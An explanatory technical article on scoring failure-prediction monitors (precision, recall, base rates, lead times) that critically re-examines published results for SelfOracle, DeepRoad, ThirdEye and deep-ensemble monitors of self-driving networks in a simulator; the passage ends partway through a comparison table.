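# Evaluating monitors that predict failures: precision, recall and detection rates for misbehaviour

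## What a failure-prediction monitor does and how it is scored

A failure-prediction monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when it predicts that the system will fail. The system can be a self-driving car, a robot, a rack of servers or a language model. Computer engineers were already predicting failures from error logs around 1990, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Researchers on automated driving adopted the idea because a neural network that has learned to drive from examples may encounter roads or weather that those examples did not cover, and nobody can test every such case in advance.

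Driving studies often report only the percentage of crashes or other failures that the monitor predicted. That figure leaves out how often the monitor raised false alarms, how early its alarms came, and how rare the failures were.

An alarm is useful only if someone or something reacts to it. In a car, the human driver can take the wheel, or the software can slow the car and bring it to a safe state. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the automated reaction self-healing. Computer operators have more options. Salfner (2010), in a set of lecture slides titled *Proactive Fault Management*, separates reactions that avoid downtime, such as lowering the load on a machine, from reactions that only shorten it, such as preparing a repair.

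Every reaction to a predicted failure has a downside. Gharib and Bondavalli point out in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems* that a car that brakes for a pedestrian who is not there may cause an accident. Salfner warns that acting on frequent wrong predictions can reduce the time a computer system is available.

### Present errors and coming failures

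Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a gap in the training data. An error is a wrong state inside the system caused by a fault. A failure occurs when the system visibly stops doing its job. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, a driving network may misplace the edge of the lane in one camera frame and get it right in the next.

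Detecting an error and predicting a failure are therefore different tasks. Testers can check an error detector's output against a correctly labelled image, but to check a failure predictor they have to wait and see what the car does. Salfner defines online failure prediction as using data gathered at runtime to identify situations that will probably develop into a failure. The output may be a yes or no, or a continuous measure of how failure-prone the situation is.

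Steering errors are hard to define. Stocco and colleagues note that nobody generally knows the best steering angle for a new stretch of road, and that a large deviation on one frame may matter less than a chain of small ones. They define misbehaviour at the level of the whole vehicle, so a network misbehaves in a scenario if its outputs cause the vehicle to violate the vehicle's requirements.

Many monitors do neither task directly. They measure how much the current input differs from the training data and treat a large difference as a warning, assuming that unusual inputs and failures tend to occur together. That assumption can be wrong, so a monitor can be excellent at spotting unusual inputs but mediocre at predicting crashes. For example, a straight road under snow may look very unusual but be easy to drive, while a bend taken too fast may look entirely familiar.

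### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a test drive yields 10,000 windows, each a short run of consecutive camera frames scored as one case. A failure follows 100 of these windows. The monitor raises an alarm in 90 of those 100, and in 495 of the 9,900 safe ones.

| | A failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
| No alarm | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

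The basic measures are ratios of these four counts.

- Recall, or true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 90%
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 495 / 9,900 = 5%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 585 = 15%
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) = 9,495 / 10,000 = 95%

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were followed by a failure. Someone who reads only "90% of failures predicted, 5% false positives" probably won't guess that 85 of every 100 alarms were false.

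Accuracy is close to useless here. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right in all 9,900 safe windows and score 99%, four percentage points higher than the monitor in the table.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it comes to 26%. The ordinary average would be 53%; the harmonic mean stays much nearer the lower of the two values, so a monitor cannot make up for terrible precision with excellent recall. Where a miss is worse than a false alarm, evaluators may use the more general F-beta score:

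F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 weights recall more heavily than precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. With β = 3, the same monitor scores 61% instead of 26%, even though its alarms are unchanged, so an F score means little without its β.

Gharib and Bondavalli object that all these measures suit a search engine better than a safety-critical machine, because they mainly reward correct predictions and give little weight to wrong ones. That is a bit strong, since misses lower recall and false alarms lower precision. But none of the standard formulas accounts for how serious an error is, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. They propose using two thresholds, having the system output "I do not know" for scores in between, and measuring how many cases fall in that middle band. The scheme depends on errors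 outside the band being negligible, which someone would have to show for rare failures.

### Thresholds and curves

Most monitors compute a score for each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The figures in the table are for a single threshold. A stricter one would give fewer false alarms and more misses. A threshold, together with the recall and false positive rate it yields, is called an operating point.

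To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, evaluators try every threshold and plot the results as a curve. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It runs from 0% on both rates, where the threshold is so high that the monitor never raises an alarm, to 100% on both, where it always raises one. The area under this curve, AUC-ROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

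The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds, and the area under it is AUC-PR. When the monitor always raises an alarm, recall is 100% and precision equals the base rate, the share of all cases that are failures. Random guessing also gets an AUC-PR of roughly the base rate, so an AUC-PR of 0.3 is poor if half the cases are failures but quite impressive if one in a hundred is.

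AUC-ROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors across datasets but also makes monitors look better than they are when failures are rare. Most of its area also lies at false positive rates above 10%, and few people would tolerate a car that raised an alarm in one of every ten safe windows. Two monitors with the same AUC-ROC can differ a lot at the low false positive rates where they would be used.

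Another common summary, especially in work on unusual inputs, is the false positive rate at 95% recall. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the positive cases, then measures the false positive rate; lower is better. This describes one operating point, though 95% is a convention. If one case in a hundred were a failure, a false positive rate of 20% would mean a precision of under 5%.

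### Why rare failures make for poor precision

Let r be recall, f the false positive rate and p the base rate. Out of N cases, pN are failures and the monitor raises an alarm in rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N cases are safe, and the monitor raises an alarm in f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. The table below shows the results for a monitor with r = 90% and f = 5% over 10,000 windows.

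| Failures among 10,000 windows | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | under 2% |

Every row describes the same monitor. It looks very good on a test set with as many failures as safe cases, but on a road where one window in a thousand leads to a failure, more than 98% of its alarms are false. The same formula can be used to find the false positive rate needed for a given precision. For half of all alarms to be true, the false positive rate has to fall from 5% to about 0.9% at a base rate of 1%, and to 0.09% at a base rate of 0.1%. Raising recall hardly helps, since at a base rate of 1% even perfect recall would only raise precision from 15% to 17%.

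Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins in a computer's logs. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real if recall is perfect, and 58% if recall is 70%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real.

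Axelsson worried most about the person who receives the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people lose all trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He admitted that nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection. His article, like those of some other authors, also uses "false alarm rate" in two senses, sometimes for the false positive rate and sometimes for the share of alarms that are false. In the 10,000-window example, the first is 5% and the second is 85%.

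At a given false positive rate, the number of false alarms a passenger experiences depends on the length of each window. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 5% rate would produce 60 false alarms, or one a minute. The passenger would probably be interrupted less often than that, because false alarms tend to come in clusters.

The argument assumes that r and f stay the same when the base rate changes, but they may not. For example, a false positive rate measured on sunny test drives can be much too low for a wet night. Low precision can also be acceptable if responding to a warning takes little effort and the failure would be terrible. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2013) analyses this trade-off for supercomputers, which regularly save a copy of their work so that a fault does not destroy all of it. A fault predictor lets the machine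 make an extra save just before a predicted fault. If the machine must treat all warnings alike, the best policy is either to act on every one or to ignore every one, depending on the predictor and the machine. If it can vary its policy, it should ignore warnings soon after a regular save, when there is little work to lose, and act on them later.

### When an alarm counts as in time

Felix Salfner, Maren Lenk and Miroslaw Malek set out the standard timing terms in their 2010 survey of online failure prediction. At time t, the monitor uses recent data to predict whether a failure will occur between t + Δtl and t + Δtl + Δtp, where Δtl is the lead time and Δtp is the prediction period, the span for which the prediction holds. The lead time must be longer than the minimal warning time, Δtw, which is how long the reaction takes. Navarro González, Andión Jiménez and Dueñas López (2018) restate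 this condition in *Optimizing Failure Prediction Time Windows Through Genetic Algorithms and Random Forests*.

With a lead time of 3 seconds and a prediction period of 5 seconds, an alarm at second 100 is correct if the failure comes between seconds 103 and 108. If the prediction period were extended to a minute, many more alarms would count as correct without improving the monitor, and the driver would know less about when to expect a failure.

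Now suppose that the driver needs 3 seconds to take over, and that 30 of the 90 true alarms in the earlier example come less than 3 seconds before the crash. Those 30 crashes happen anyway, so the monitor's useful recall is only 60%. Aupy and colleagues apply the same rule to their supercomputers. They count a prediction that comes too late to complete the extra save as an unpredicted fault, which lowers recall. *Two Birds with One Network* (2018), on predicting equipment failures, builds the rule into its labels. It sets aside a "filter window" just before each failure and counts an alarm as correct only if it falls within a stretch of time before that window.

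Alarms can also come too early. *Analysis of key flavors of event-driven predictive maintenance* (2021) counts such alarms as false positives because they would trigger unnecessary maintenance. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) adds a requirement that the alarm stay on without a break until the failure occurs. If the predicted probability dips briefly below the threshold shortly before the failure, the failure counts as missed, however long the alarm had been on.

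Papers define lead time differently. In the maintenance study just mentioned, it is the interval between the first valid alarm and the failure, which is the usual meaning in reported results. *Measuring lead times for failure prediction* (Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the time between the occurrence of a fault and the failure. That interval is a property of the monitored system, and it must be long enough for both the prediction and the preventive action. Average lead times usually cover only the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses all the hard, sudden ones may still have a long average lead time.

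A monitor can also easily give early warnings by raising alarms freely. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) compares ways of predicting faults in the graphics processors of industrial computing clusters. One method warned of a certain fault earlier than the paper's own system did, but only 18% of its alarms were real. For another fault, the same method caught every case but raised 121 false alarms. Its precision was 4.7%, or about six real cases among 127 alarms.

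### Four choices behind every score

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a failure. Stocco and colleagues define misbehaviour to include jerky steering as well as collisions. Counting jerky steering raises the base rate of failures and the precision of any monitor that reacts to it. Missing an instance of jerky steering then lowers recall as much as missing a collision, unless the evaluators report the two separately.

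They also choose a unit to count, which can be a frame, a window, a whole drive or a failure event. If every frame counts, one long slide off the road can produce dozens of true positives. *Analysis of key flavors of event-driven predictive maintenance* counts at most one true positive for each failure, however many alarms preceded it, but counts every premature alarm separately. Rules for merging alarms also change the counts. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, removing the pause between repeated alerts made the system's results worse for all four types of fault studied.

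A monitor's score also depends on which safe cases the test includes. Easy drives in nominal conditions, meaning conditions like those the system was trained in, produce few false alarms. Difficult drives that ended well produce more, and they are a harder test because the monitor must distinguish a dangerous storm from one the car can handle. The number of safe cases also matters, because keeping all the crashes and discarding most of the uneventful driving raises precision.

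Finally, someone has to set the alarm threshold. Stocco and colleagues choose an acceptable false alarm rate and derive the threshold from safe driving alone, which an engineer could do before a car goes on the road. Other evaluators fix recall at 95%, or report only the area under a curve and leave the threshold open. Tuning the threshold for the best F1 score on the test failures requires knowing which cases will fail, which an operator would not know in advance.

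## SelfOracle: "77% of misbehaviours predicted" in a driving simulator

Stocco, Calzana, Weiss and Tonella built SelfOracle to predict misbehaviours in self-driving cars. It monitors a car's camera images and raises an alarm when the road looks too different from the roads in its training data. At a software engineering conference in 2020, they reported that it predicted 77% of misbehaviours up to six seconds in advance. The 77% is the recall of the best of five versions of the monitor, measured in a simulator at one alarm threshold. At the same threshold, 72% of the alarms were false.

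### From camera image to alarm

The core of SelfOracle is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a much shorter code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. Stocco and Calzana trained it only on images from normal driving, which here meant sunny laps. It became good at rebuilding sunny roads and does worse on anything else, such as the same road at night or in heavy rain. The difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′ is the reconstruction error. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, with C colour channels, it is the average squared difference over all the pixel values:

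d(x, x′) = Σ (x − x′)² / (W × H × C)

One strange frame can have a high error without affecting the driving. SelfOracle therefore averages the error over the last k frames and compares that average with the threshold. Any k from 4 to 15 gave about the same results.

The threshold comes from normal driving alone. An engineer picks an acceptable false alarm rate, ε, and looks for the error that normal frames exceed with probability ε. Reading that value directly off the recorded errors doesn't work well, since very high errors are rare in normal driving. Above the highest recorded error the estimated false alarm rate would be exactly zero, which is too optimistic. Stocco and Calzana instead fit a gamma distribution to the errors, a smooth curve for positive quantities with a long tail on the right. If F(e) is the probability that a normal frame has an error of at most e, the threshold θ is

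θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

For one of the driving systems in the study, the best-fitting gamma curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392. These values give an average error of 15 / 392, or 0.038, and a threshold of about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

The researchers justify the gamma curve by assuming that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution, which would make the sum of the squared errors roughly gamma-distributed. This argument is loose, because if the pixel errors were independent and of similar size, the shape parameter would be half the number of pixel values. That would put it in the thousands at least, but the fitted value was 15. A better reason to use the curve is that it matched the histogram of errors quite well.

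SelfOracle scores the camera images and uses no information from inside the network that steers the car. Engineers can therefore attach it to any camera-based driving system without modifying that system, but its scores don't measure how well the system is handling the conditions. A good driving system and a bad one on the same rainy bend receive similar images, so they get similar scores.

Stocco and Calzana tried five networks for the rebuilding step and got the 77% result with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns a probability distribution over its codes. Three of the others were also autoencoders: a simple one with a single hidden layer (SAE), a deeper one (DAE), and a convolutional one (CAE). The fifth was an LSTM, a network with a memory, which predicts the current frame from the preceding ones.

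### Seventy-two drives

Public collections of driving images contained no crashes, so the researchers had to produce their own images in a simulator from Udacity, an online education company. They used three driving networks that others had published: Epoch, Chauffeur and Nvidia's DAVE-2. All three learn to steer by imitating a human driver. DAVE-2 and Epoch compute a steering angle from the current image, while Chauffeur also uses the previous 100.

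The researchers collected 124,638 training images by driving ten laps on each of three tracks, named Lake, Jungle and Mountain, at up to 30 miles per hour. They aimed for networks that could drive several laps in normal conditions without a crash, because the experiment would have been meaningless otherwise.

They then modified the simulator to inject conditions absent from the training data. Each network drove each track under eight conditions:

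- the normal conditions of the training laps
- a cycle of day and night
- rain
- snow
- fog
- the day and night cycle combined with rain, with snow, or with fog

The 72 simulations covered every combination of three networks, three tracks and eight conditions, and each lasted two laps. Conditions were unusual in 63 of them, and the weather in those runs varied in 60-second cycles. Rain, for example, ranged from 100 to 10,000 simulated particles a second, so every part of a track had both light and heavy rain.

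The paper's broad definition of misbehaviour includes jerky steering, but the experiment counted only collisions and "out-of-bound episodes", in which the car leaves the road. The simulator recorded these automatically and moved the car to the next marked point on the track so the run could continue. It recorded 765, or about 12 per run in unusual conditions. Below, "crash" means either kind of event.

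### Which crashes and which windows count

The monitor did not intervene in any of these drives. The researchers recorded the images, cut them into windows of 30 frames (about three seconds), and checked afterwards where SelfOracle would have raised an alarm. A window's label depends on its position relative to the nearest crash.

| Position | Label | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 51 frames before a crash | Anomalous window | An alarm is a hit, silence is a miss |
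| 50 to 1 frames before a crash | Reaction period | Ignored |
| 1 to 60 frames after a crash | Healing period | Ignored |
| Other crash-free stretches | Normal windows of 30 frames | An alarm is a false alarm |

The reaction period represents the time a driver or safety system would need to prevent the crash. An alarm in those last 50 frames, a little over four seconds, gets no credit because it would come too late. This is stricter than many evaluations, which accept any alarm before the failure. The healing period gives the car time to get back on the road, so the after-effects of one crash don't count as warning signs of the next.

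A crash counts towards the score only if the anomalous window and reaction period before it contain no other crash and do not overlap a healing period. A crash less than 140 frames (60 + 30 + 50) after another, which is 11 to 14 seconds at the simulator's frame rate, therefore has no anomalous window and is not counted. This rule most likely explains why the totals include only 526 of the 765 recorded crashes.

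The 77% is 405 of the 526 crashes on which SelfOracle was scored. Those 405 are 53% of all recorded crashes, but it would be unfair to call 53% the recall, because nobody scored the monitor on the other 239. Most of the 239 happened soon after another crash, presumably on the worst stretches of road in the worst weather, and SelfOracle may well have been raising an alarm during many of them. They would matter less in real traffic, because a car usually stops after it crashes.

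### Results at two thresholds

The researchers compared SelfOracle with the part of an earlier system, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepRoad*, that checks whether a camera image resembles the training images. The table gives totals across all three driving networks in the unusual conditions. ε is the false alarm rate that the threshold should produce in normal driving.

| Monitor | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
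|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, ε = 5% | 405 | 121 | 1,027 | 7,622 | 77% | 11.9% | 28% |
| VAE, ε = 1% | 294 | 232 | 619 | 11,208 | 56% | 5.2% | 32% |
| SAE, ε = 5% | 381 | 145 | 898 | 7,553 | 72% | 10.6% | 30% |
| SAE, ε = 1% | 314 | 212 | 598 | 10,680 | 60% | 5.3% | 34% |
| DeepRoad, ε = 5% | 172 | 354 | 1,246 | 11,651 | 33% | 9.7% | 12% |
| DeepRoad, ε = 1% | 110 | 416 | 909 | 13,442 | 21% | 6.3% | 11% |

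An average run in unusual conditions lasted about 15 minutes and contained eight scored crashes. The VAE at the looser threshold predicted six of them and raised 16 false alarms. It classified 87% of windows correctly, less than the 94% that a monitor would achieve by never raising an alarm.

The stricter threshold removes 408 false alarms but also loses 111 hits, so precision rises only from 28% to 32%. At this threshold the SAE, the simplest of the five networks, has higher recall and precision than the VAE, so the choice of the VAE as "best" depends on the threshold.

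Over all thresholds, the VAE has an AUC-ROC of 0.924 and an AUC-PR of 0.320. The AUC-PR is much lower because crashes are rare. There are 526 among the 9,175 scored windows (5.7%), so random guessing would get an AUC-PR of about 0.06. The VAE does far better than guessing, but most of its alarms are false.

The results for the separate driving networks show how much precision depends on the car being monitored. Chauffeur was the best driver of the three, with 121 scored crashes against 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. On Chauffeur's drives the VAE had its highest recall (81%), its lowest false positive rate (9.6%) and its highest AUC-ROC (0.951). But it also had its lowest AUC-PR and its lowest precision, 20%, compared with 33% on DAVE-2 and 32% on Epoch. Precision was lower because there were fewer crashes to find in the same weather, and SelfOracle could not account for Chauffeur's ability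 to handle more of it.

The LSTM had the highest AUC-PR of all the versions, 0.329, but at ε = 5% it caught only 10% of crashes. Its false positive rate in normal driving was close to zero instead of the intended 5%, so the fitted threshold was far too high. Stocco and Calzana note the absence of false alarms as a good result, but it is also a sign that the gamma curve did not fit this network's errors. A reader who compared the versions only by AUC-PR would have picked a monitor that hardly ever goes off.

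### False alarms in normal driving and in bad weather

For the VAE, the gamma method worked about as intended at ε = 5%, with a false positive rate of 4.6% in the nine runs under normal conditions. At ε = 1% the rate was 0.2%, five times lower than the target, which means fewer false alarms than intended. Stocco and Calzana take the agreement between target and measured rate as evidence that the gamma curve describes the errors accurately. I would put less weight on it, if only because the two rates have different units.

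ε refers to the raw error of a single frame, while the measured rate refers to whole windows and smoothed errors. Smoothing lowers the number of alarms, and counting a window as soon as the monitor goes off anywhere in it raises the number, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

The false positive rate was much higher in the unusual conditions, at 11.9% against 4.6% for the looser threshold and 5.2% against 0.2% for the stricter one. Stocco and Calzana expected this increase and call it moderate. Light injected rain or fog makes the track look different from the training laps, so SelfOracle raises an alarm, but the car still drives safely and the alarm counts as false. Stocco and Calzana therefore regard the rate in these conditions as an overestimate.

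The explanation is convincing, but it is hardly a reason to discount the figure. If a driver gets a warning in light rain and then has no trouble, that warning is a false alarm in the ordinary sense.

Crashes are far rarer on real roads than in these drives, so even at the 4.6% false-alarm rate from normal driving, nearly all alarms would be false.

### The safe windows that disappear

The number of safe windows differs between rows of the results table, although it should be the same because all the monitors processed the same recorded drives. False alarms and true negatives add up to 8,649 for the VAE at ε = 5%, 11,827 for the VAE at ε = 1%, and 12,897 for DeepRoad at ε = 5%. The total is 16,242 for the CAE at ε = 1%, which raised no alarms in unusual conditions.

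The differences come from a rule about repeated alarms. Stocco and Calzana assume that one alarm would start the car's safety response and that further alarms during that response would change nothing. They therefore count only the first false alarm in an unbroken series and exclude the rest from the analysis, so monitors that raise more alarms have fewer safe windows in their denominators.

For the VAE at the looser threshold, 16,242 − 8,649 = 7,593 windows are missing. If all of them were repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, the monitor raised an alarm in 7,593 + 1,027 = 8,620 safe windows, or 53% of the total. Each counted false alarm then represents about eight consecutive windows, or 25 seconds. That length is plausible given weather that comes and goes in 60-second cycles, but it is much longer than the 60-frame healing period.

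A monitor that went off at random in 53% of windows would catch about 53% of the crashes. The VAE caught 77%, which is clearly better than chance but much less impressive than catching 77% with a false positive rate of 11.9%. If each window with an alarm counted separately, the VAE's precision would be 405 / (405 + 8,620), or 4.5%, compared with a base rate of 3.1%.

The AUC-ROC of 0.924 must also have been computed from reduced counts. An ROC curve that passes through a false positive rate of 53% and a recall of 77% cannot rise above 77% recall to the left of that point or above 100% to the right of it, so the area under it is at most 0.53 × 0.77 + 0.47 × 1, or about 0.88. Because safe windows drop out of the counts as the threshold falls, the area no longer equals the chance that a random crash case scores higher than a random safe one.

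Merging repeated alarms is reasonable because a passenger experiences one long warning as one interruption, and counting it eight times would exaggerate the nuisance. But the evaluation merges alarms only in safe windows. An alarm that began long before a crash and continued into its anomalous window could count first as a false alarm and then as a hit. No safety response ran in these recordings, and if the car had slowed down or handed over control at the first alarm, that crash might not have happened. Reporting the number of separate alarms per hour and the share of time spent in alarm would have avoided most of these problems.

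### How fair a baseline was DeepRoad?

Zhang and colleagues designed the image check in DeepRoad to reject unsuitable inputs. It passes each image through VGGNet, a network already trained to recognise objects, and extracts features that describe the content and texture of the scene. It reduces these features to three numbers, uses them to calculate the image's average distance to the nearest images in a sample of the training data, and rejects the image if that distance is too large.

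DeepRoad's original evaluation used 600 images each of sunny, rainy and snowy driving, with the rainy and snowy images taken from YouTube videos. At one threshold, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The evaluation did not test whether a rejected image was followed by a crash, so the comparison used DeepRoad for a task it had not been evaluated on.

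The code for the check was not publicly available, so Stocco and Calzana reimplemented it from its description. They used 3,000 training images instead of 600, at a higher resolution, and replaced the autoencoder with the check, keeping the same smoothing and gamma-based threshold. Some of these choices favoured the check, but the threshold method worked poorly for it at ε = 1%, where its false positive rate in normal driving was 4.0%.

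At ε = 5%, DeepRoad caught 33% of crashes and the VAE caught 77%. Their false positive rates were 9.7% and 11.9%, which the researchers describe as comparable. Repeated alarms complicate that comparison too. By the same subtraction as before, DeepRoad was in alarm in about 28% of safe windows and the VAE in about 53%. The VAE at its stricter threshold is a better match for DeepRoad, because it was in alarm in about 31% of safe windows, and it still caught 56% of crashes. SelfOracle therefore does have an advantage over this version of DeepRoad, but a smaller one than the gap between 77% and 33%. It was also faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per prediction compared with DeepRoad's 45.

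### One percent, 4.6 percent and 84 out of 765

The summary of these results changed between publications. In the introduction to the October 2019 preprint, Stocco and Calzana give 1% as the false alarm rate in normal driving that corresponds to the 77%. Their table gives 4.6% at the threshold that yields 77%. The 1% is the target rate for the stricter threshold, where the VAE's measured rate was 0.2% and its recall was 56%. The introduction therefore combines the recall from one threshold with the target false alarm rate from another, and no version of SelfOracle in the table achieved both.

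The same sentence appears in a technical report that Stocco and Calzana dated August 2019. The 2020 conference paper omits it and gives the 77% in its introduction without a false alarm rate. It also omits the preprint's claim that SelfOracle outperformed DeepRoad "by a factor almost equal to 3". At the looser threshold, the VAE's recall is 2.4 times DeepRoad's, and its AUC-PR is twice as high. Some ratios at the stricter threshold are close to three. For example, the VAE's precision is 32% and DeepRoad's is 11%.

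A poster by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues for the same conference, *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders*, introduced another error. It reports that the VAE correctly predicted 589 out of 765 misbehaviours and raised 84 false alarms out of 765. The accompanying two-page abstract repeats these figures, which match the rounded rates multiplied by 765 (77% of 765 is 589, and 11% is 84).

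In the experiment, the monitor had 405 hits among 526 scored crashes and 1,027 false alarms among 8,649 safe windows. The poster's figures of 589 hits and 84 false alarms are not experimental counts. The false alarm figure is the more misleading of the two, because a false positive rate is a share of safe windows and cannot be multiplied by a number of crashes. Someone who calculated precision from the poster would get 589 / (589 + 84), or 88%, when the correct value is 405 / (405 + 1,027), or 28%.

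Later work in the same simulator also led with the percentage of misbehaviours predicted. For example, *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) reports that its monitor predicts up to 93%, 83% and 80% of misbehaviours for the three driving networks, but the abstract gives no false alarm rate with those figures.

### What "six seconds in advance" means

The lead time in the headline comes from a separate experiment. The researchers varied the reaction period, which moves the anomalous window closer to or further from the crash, and recalculated the AUC-PR each time. The scores fell only slightly at longer reaction periods and remained fairly high at 60 frames, or about six seconds. The researchers had expected prediction to get much harder.

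The 77% comes from the main experiment, which used a reaction period of 50 frames. The labelling rule accepts only hits that fall 50 to 80 frames before the crash, or roughly four to eight seconds. Six seconds is within that range, but it is not an average of measured warning times. The researchers did not report a recall for the 60-frame setting.

Stocco and Calzana were surprised by how little the scores fell, and they urge caution about the result. The injected conditions were designed to grow gradually and continuously, and the tracks contain a fairly high level of unusual features nearly all the time, so signs of trouble appear in the images long before a crash. Six seconds is a tenth of the weather cycle, so the rain six seconds before a crash looks much like the rain during it. A monitor can get a good score six seconds ahead by recognising heavy rain, without any information about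 when or where the car will leave the road.

Stocco and colleagues omit the caution from the poster, where they write that all versions of SelfOracle predict a misbehaviour "on average" up to 60 frames ahead. That would include the CAE, which caught 19 of the 526 scored crashes at the looser threshold and none at the stricter one.

The drives also contained no sudden hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The image six seconds earlier may show nothing unusual, in which case a monitor that relies on unfamiliar scenery would have nothing to detect.

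## ThirdEye and deep ensembles: the same monitors ranked differently in two studies

SelfOracle scores only the camera image, so it doesn't directly measure how well the driving network is performing. Two later studies tested monitors that use the driving network itself. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presented a monitor that scores which parts of the image influence the steering. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) measured how much the steering angles predicted by several driving networks differ.

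Both studies included SelfOracle for comparison and used the same collection of simulated drives. They ranked the monitors by F3, a version of the F score that favours recall, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2022, ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57. In 2024, SelfOracle scored 75, ThirdEye 66, and an ensemble of 50 networks 94. Most of the reversal between ThirdEye and SelfOracle seems to come from changes in how the researchers scored the monitors.

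### Attention maps and disagreeing networks

ThirdEye starts from an attention map, an image showing how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. An existing method called SmoothGrad produces the map by taking the derivative of the steering angle f(x) with respect to every pixel of the image x. A single derivative is erratic, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image 20 times and averages the results:

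h(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂x, with n = 20

On a sunny road, the attention map is brightest along the lane edges. In an example from a few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the attention has moved to the background.

Stocco and Nunes tried three ways of reducing a map to one number: its average brightness, its change from the previous frame, and the error of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct maps from normal driving. The second and third tied for the best result. The published formula for the change averages the differences between two maps over all pixels, so increases and decreases in brightness cancel out. A bright patch that moved from the lane to the sky would score zero. The code may well use absolute differences, because the gamma distribution that ThirdEye fits to the scores requires positive numbers. ThirdEye then takes the highest score in each window and sets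 its threshold to give an expected false positive rate of 5% in normal driving.

Grewal and colleagues tested two other methods. A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. If M networks output the steering angles O₁ to O_M, with average Ō, the monitor's score is their standard deviation:

σ = √( Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)² / M )

Five networks that choose 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 degrees have a score of 0.6. If fog makes them choose −6, 1, 3, 9 and 13 degrees, the score rises to 6.6.

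Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network. Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training. If engineers leave it on afterwards, the same image gives a slightly different steering angle each time. The best version in the study had a dropout rate of 5% and processed every image 32 times.

On an ordinary processor, an ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, an ensemble of 50 took 17.7, and SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. If that figure refers to the ensemble of five, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second per image, which is too slow for a camera that takes ten or more frames a second.

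### Seventy-one drives and two sets of results

The shared benchmark consists of one-lap drives in the Udacity simulator with Nvidia's DAVE-2 network. It has three parts:

- Extreme weather: 21 drives from the SelfOracle study, covering its seven unusual conditions, with large changes in light.
- Moderate weather: 30 drives with rain, snow or fog at ten intensities each, without the changes in light.
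- Mutants: 20 sunny drives by defective copies of DAVE-2, for instance copies that had learned from wrongly labelled images. Stocco and Nunes left out mutants that failed all the time.

The evaluation used a one-second detection window, placed one, two or three seconds before each failure, and counted a hit if ThirdEye raised an alarm in it. The headline result, that ThirdEye predicted 98% of misbehaviours up to three seconds in advance, is its recall at the three-second lead time. Averaged over all three lead times, recall was 99% and precision 44%, so more than half of the alarms were false.

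The table gives precision, recall and F3, in that order, averaged over the three lead times. The bottom row weights each part of the benchmark equally, although mutants caused 66% of the failures in 2022.

| | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 | ThirdEye, 2024 | 50 networks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 23 / 87 / 33 | 30 / 100 / 80 | 72 / 95 / 92 | 19 / 94 / 66 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
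| Moderate weather | 23 / 98 / 69 | 34 / 96 / 80 | 44 / 84 / 76 | 12 / 75 / 47 | 91 / 90 / 90 |
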